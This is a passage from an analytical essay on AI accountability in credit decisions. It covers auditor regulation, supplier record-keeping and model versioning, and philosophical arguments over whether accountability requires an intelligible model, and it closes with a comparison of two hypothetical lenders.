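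California and Virginia are trying to create a profession of auditors first. California's SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars unregistered people from conducting AI audits. The registration rule should keep out unqualified firms, but depending on how the state defines an audit, it could also discourage journalists and academics who test systems from outside, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. Virginia's HB 797 only requires a state commission to study licensing and recommend legislation.

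The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. The six companies that told the White House they would hire auditors by the end of December 2026 were carrying out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before they have those standards. Unlike the Illinois law, the accord imposes no legal duty, and a developer that dropped out would mainly risk embarrassment.

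### When a supplier has the evidence

These duties assume that a company can find out how its system reached a decision, but often it can't because another company runs the system. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot's article for an association of privacy professionals, describes AI-assisted decisions as chains of models, data sources, software and human steps under the control of different organisations. A company that uses an outside AI service often logs the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds that shaped the result.

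Suppose the lender rents its learned model from a supplier. On 3 March, version 7 of the model gives an applicant a score of 8, and the lender refuses them. The supplier replaces version 7 with version 8 in June. In September the applicant asks for an explanation. The lender still has the application and the score, but when it submits the same data again, version 8 returns a 14, which is high enough for approval. The lender has no way to examine version 7, and a counterfactual calculated from version 8 would not explain the March refusal.

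One remedy is to put the duty to explain on the company that has the evidence. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender or other customer "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. CK could therefore demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet as well as a reason from the phone company. This remedy works less well if a lender combines several scores with its own rules, because no single supplier then knows how the lender reached its decision.

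American law makes the lender responsible for giving reasons. The withdrawn 2022 circular held lenders responsible even if third parties supplied their models, according to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*. The regulation makes no exception for purchased models either. A lender also can't simply pass on the main factors behind a credit score it bought, because the CFPB commentary treats those as a separate disclosure that doesn't replace the lender's own reasons. Lenders therefore have good cause to refuse any model that doesn't give reasons for its outputs, although a small lender may have little influence over a large supplier.

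Article 13 of the AI Act requires a provider's instructions to help deployers interpret a system's output and, where relevant, collect and read its logs. Article 25 requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Both articles apply to credit scoring only from December 2027. Even then, a provider could satisfy Article 13 with general instructions that don't explain any particular refusal of credit.

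Piernot points out that nobody may be able to trace a disputed result to a particular configuration unless someone recorded the versions and changes. The lender's contract could require the supplier to keep these records, store every version it retires, and rerun old cases on request. The supplier could rerun them on its own computers without revealing the model, and a regulator could watch if the applicant doubted the result. The GDPR already lets data protection authorities demand the information they need from companies that process data on a lender's behalf.

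The contract also has to specify how long the supplier keeps everything. The AI Act's general minimum for logs is six months, although other laws can require longer. Without that term, if the lender refused an applicant in March and the applicant complained in October, the supplier could already have lawfully deleted the log.

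## Whether accountability requires intelligibility

A lender that keeps its logs and can rerun its old models has plenty to show a regulator, even if nobody understands the models. Some people think that this isn't enough, because nobody can properly answer for a system they don't understand. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To be accountable, an organisation has to give an account of its conduct that somebody else can judge.
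2. Nobody can judge that account without understanding why the organisation's system acted as it did.
3. An unintelligible system permits no such understanding.
4. Nobody can therefore hold an organisation to account for what its unintelligible system does.

Bovens's definition supports the first premise, since it requires an actor to explain itself to a forum that passes judgment. Floridi and Cowls rely on something like the second when they combine intelligibility and accountability in one principle. The third is too strong, because intelligibility depends on the purpose. Nobody can trace how the lender's learned model turns its inputs into a score, but anyone who can query it can find out whether a different address would have changed a particular decision. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise.

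### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argues that it is a mistake to insist on explanations from medical AI, since doctors already use treatments they don't fully understand. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century without being sure why it does. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know most of the relevant causes, but medical theories are often less reliable than the trials that test them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning. They could have explained this clearly to every patient, but a series of clinical trials showed that it was false.

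London wants regulators to treat a diagnostic model much like a drug. They would approve it only for tasks on which it has proved accurate, compare it with existing care in trials, and keep rechecking it. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls a similar case from physics. Physicists used Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result from many random trials, even when the simulations were impossible to follow in practice.

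The second premise is false in the case of a drug company, which can give a regulator an account of its conduct without knowing how its drug works. The company can show how it ran its trials, how many patients recovered and what side effects they had, and the regulator can refuse approval if the evidence is poor.

There are still reasons to want an explanation when a model has good trial results. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it may keep them from working well on new patients, or keep doctors from making good decisions with them. To address the concern about new patients, London proposes testing a model on several datasets that reflect the places where hospitals will use it.

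This would be harder for a lender than for a hospital, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. A city has a similar problem when it detects fraud mainly among the people it investigates. The lender could approve a random sample of the people its model rejects, but it would have to bear the losses.

Lending also differs from medicine in who benefits from accuracy. A patient has good reason to take a drug that has worked in trials, even if no one can explain how it works, because it will probably help them. An accurate credit score mainly helps the lender, and a refused applicant gains little from knowing that the model is usually right about other people. London's conclusion may therefore hold for a model used to read scans but not for one used to refuse loans.

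### Other ways to the same ends

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that people usually want an interpretable model for some further purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and should ask how best to achieve that purpose. In her view, if they start by demanding interpretability, they mistake one possible solution for the problem and overlook the others. She also argues that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a particular technical feature makes an algorithm interpretable.

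In the lender's case, several aims don't require anyone to understand the model. A regulator worried about discrimination can run an outcome test, an applicant worried about errors can ask to see their file, and cryptographic proofs can show that the lender applied the same rule to everyone. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, similarly recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems.

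But people can only find a substitute for an aim they have already thought of. For example, researchers discovered that the pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low risk by inspecting the model. London replies that the rating was correct for patients who receive the usual intensive care, and that the error would be using the model to decide who needs that care. This is a fair defence of the model, but a hospital that hadn't noticed the pattern would have been more likely to make that error.

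The argument that people can find surprises by reading a model is weaker when they have only post-hoc explanations. In the experiments with dog photographs and census data, people using explanation tools often missed the faults that researchers had planted.

### Whether people explain themselves any better

If accountability required revealing how a decision was made, human loan officers would have trouble meeting that requirement too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people don't meet. They quote a researcher who says that a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance than a dishevelled one with a human credit checker. The checker probably wouldn't record the applicant's clothes as a reason, and might not know that they had affected the decision.

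Zerilli and colleagues borrow three levels of explanation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, one could in principle explain this by the physics of her brain, or by how the parts of her brain work together. But her friends want to hear about her beliefs and desires, for instance that she is saving to buy a home. Judges and officials also justify their decisions at this level, and Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of algorithms should aim for something similar. They support a right to explanation of some kind, but object to the House of Lords committee's willingness to give up accuracy for greater transparency in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where human decision-makers can't show their inner workings either.

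In their NIST report on explainable AI, Phillips and colleagues review research on how well people explain their own decisions. They write that in studies of "choice blindness", people misremember what they chose and then give reasons for choices they never made. People are also wrong about which facial features they use to recognise someone, and they often seem to decide first and find reasons afterwards. Having to put a judgement into words can make it worse. For example, people detect lies more accurately through indirect tasks than when they have to say outright whether someone is lying. Phillips and colleagues conclude that people's explanations of their own judgements are "largely unreliable", although people do better than chance at estimating how likely a particular decision is to be right.

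In its comment on the 2020 draft, IEEE called the literature behind this review "very limited and non-representative" and asked NIST to rewrite or remove the section. According to IEEE, research on legal practice, human factors and expert decisions shows that people can explain themselves accurately in certain contexts if they follow certain practices. IEEE didn't name any of this research in its comment, and NIST kept a version of the review in its final report.

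The objection still seems reasonable. Experiments on faces and lies tell us little about a loan officer who works through a checklist and writes down reasons before deciding. But IEEE's wording suggests that people need practices like these to explain themselves reliably, so an employer can't assume an officer's explanation is accurate just because a person gave it.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates Zerilli and colleagues' argument in two steps. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the argument. Even someone who accepts the first step can doubt the second, because if loan officers and models are equally opaque, perhaps lenders should make both more transparent.

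Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for algorithms. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. In Dennett's terms, the aircraft's stability software "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to push the nose down. This description fits the events but does not help prevent another crash. To do that, engineers had to know that the software relied heavily on a single sensor, which had malfunctioned.

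Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can redesign an algorithm much more easily than a brain, so they bear more responsibility for what the algorithm does. They treat the higher standard as a default that could be relaxed if it might block a breakthrough that depended on an opaque model.

The reasons people give for their decisions also help hold them accountable, even when those reasons are inaccurate. A loan officer who rejects an applicant and writes "income too low" has committed to that reason, even if the real cause was the applicant's clothes. A manager can ask why the officer approved somebody with a lower income last week, and can discipline an officer who has no good answer. When a model makes the decisions, someone at the lender has to take responsibility for the reasons behind them.

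### Choices that somebody made

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that accountability should start with the people who design and use a computer system. He considers it a category error to call the system inscrutable, because responsibility belongs to those people. Someone decided that the system was fit for a purpose, and a reviewer can always examine that decision by asking who set the requirements, what alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and how they know that the system meets the requirements in practice.

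Kroll also gives the example of a credit model that learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes. Even if the correlation is strong, a lender that examined the model properly would reject it, because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy and applicants could easily borrow a suit. Kroll calls it "malpractice" to deploy a system without finding out whether it is adequate. He compares this with medicine, where a doctor can face punishment for careless treatment even though nobody can foresee exactly how a patient will respond. If Kroll is right, a lender can't escape blame by saying that its model is too complicated to understand, since it chose to use the model.

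This changes what the second premise requires. A court judging the lender's conduct has more need to understand why the lender's managers relied on the model than how the model calculated a score.

But a learned model can contain rules that nobody chose, such as the penalty on higher earners in district B. An investigator could question the lender's managers at length without discovering that penalty.

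Kroll accepts that information about a system's design is not enough, and wants organisations to measure its inputs, outputs and effects as well. With both kinds of evidence, a regulator can judge whether the lender was careless, but the refused applicant may still not know what happened in their own case. Kroll argues that an individual right to explanation would not enable people to understand particular decisions, and would neglect unfairness between groups.

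### What audit results leave out

Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, all of which he was qualified for. Each application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest rating. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint with the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

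In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) discusses this case as a possible objection to such a right. Behm never received an explanation, but a single piece of evidence was enough for a complaint, and audits can also produce evidence of unfairness. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that an employer rejected them because of their credit score may not know that employers treat these scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that they are a doubtful one. To challenge the decision, the person needs to know why the employer thought the score was relevant.

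Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on what she calls "informed self-advocacy". People should be able to have a say in the rules that govern them, plan their lives around those rules, and challenge mistakes or unfair treatment. This matters most when an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of these things because he never learns the charge against him or the rules of the court.

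A good audit result does little to help people work out how to get a different decision. A rejected loan applicant may learn from an auditor's report that the lender treats all districts equally and still not know whether to pay off a debt or look for a better-paid job before applying again.

Vredenburgh asks only for a general description of the rules and the reasons for them, along with free experts who can help people use it, as caseworkers help people who claim benefits. This responds to the worry that good explanations would be too expensive for institutions to produce or too complicated for people to use. To plan, people also need to know what generally leads to the result the institution wants, such as a repaid loan.

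A general description of how an algorithm works can be enough to help people correct its mistakes. The Australian government used an algorithm to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so people with seasonal work appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing. Many received demands for debts they didn't owe. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own case.

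Vredenburgh would sometimes rule out using an opaque system. On this view, people must have the opportunity to learn how to comply with the rules if a decision has high stakes and concerns a harm or something they are entitled to. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement, so the lender's learned model would be hard to defend unless the lender could describe its main rules accurately. An average penalty of 8 points for district B would not be an accurate description, since no applicant loses 8 points. Vredenburgh recognises that a simplified rule may give people only the illusion of understanding.

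Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes, but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. An explanation is also of little use to someone who can't appeal, as Vredenburgh acknowledges. Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design, who stressed that neither explanations nor ways to contest decisions are effective when the policy behind a system conflicts with the values of trustworthy AI. For example, an applicant could understand the old formula's district penalty and still lose an appeal because the lender had applied it correctly.

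### Two lenders

Suppose two lenders, Alder and Birch, serve the same city. Alder uses a machine-learning model that nobody can interpret. Independent auditors test its results every three months and have found that it approves applicants from different ethnic groups at nearly equal rates, and that borrowers in every group repay equally well. Birch uses an old points formula and publishes it on its website, but nobody has ever examined its results.

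Suppose that all of Birch's applicants earn £30,000 and have clean records. Applicants from outside district B score 12 and get the loan, while those in district B score 4 and don't. If 80% of one ethnic group and 10% of another live in district B, Birch approves 20% of applicants from the first group and 90% from the second. Every refused applicant can work out exactly why Birch refused them, but none can tell from their own letter that there is a 70-percentage-point gap in approval rates.

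Alder has no such gap, but suppose somebody else's missed payment ends up in an applicant's file. At Birch, the applicant would see that they lost 10 points for it. Alder might send the applicant only a refusal, and auditors comparing thousands of decisions would be unlikely to notice one wrong file.

| Question | Alder: unreadable but tested | Birch: readable but never checked |
|---|---|---|
| Did a mistake in my file cost me the loan? | The applicant can't tell | The applicant can redo the sum |
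| What would get me approved? | The applicant can't tell | The applicant can work it out |
| Does the lender approve ethnic groups at similar rates? | The auditors' results show that it does | Nobody knows |
| Why did the lender choose this model or formula? | Its managers have to explain | Its managers have to explain |

A regulator can hold Alder to account for its results. It can set a limit on the gap between groups, read the auditors' figures, and fine Alder if it exceeds the limit. It can also question the managers who chose the model. The second premise is therefore false for Alder's regulator, though it is much closer to true for Alder's applicants, who can't judge whether Alder treated them properly as individuals.

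People can hold Birch to account for individual decisions and for the rule itself. An applicant can dispute a wrong entry, and a journalist can ask why anyone should lose 8 points for their address, but somebody with authority still has to hear the complaint. Nobody can hold Birch to account for the 70-point gap until someone measures it. No one has yet estimated it, though a researcher could do so without Birch's help, using the formula and public figures on income and ethnicity.

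London and Krishnan would probably prefer Alder. Vredenburgh would criticize both lenders, because Alder's applicants don't know its rules and Birch's applicants don't know the reason for its rules. Kroll would presumably ask both lenders' managers the same questions, and Birch's managers would have trouble explaining why they had never checked their results.

Both lenders could do better without changing their models. Alder could show refused applicants their data and tell them what its model would have decided if particular facts had been different. An auditor could check these answers by querying the model. Many applicants would then understand the decisions well enough for their purposes, although the model would be as unreadable as before. Birch could compare approval rates in a few hundred files, and would then have to defend the district penalty or drop it.

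Birch's improvements would be cheaper, and its applicants wouldn't need an auditor to confirm that its explanations were true. If the two models predict repayment equally well, a regulator has good reason to prefer Birch's model, provided it has been tested. The choice is harder if Alder's model is much more accurate, because some of the people Birch refuses would have repaid, and a clear explanation does little to make up for being wrongly refused a loan.
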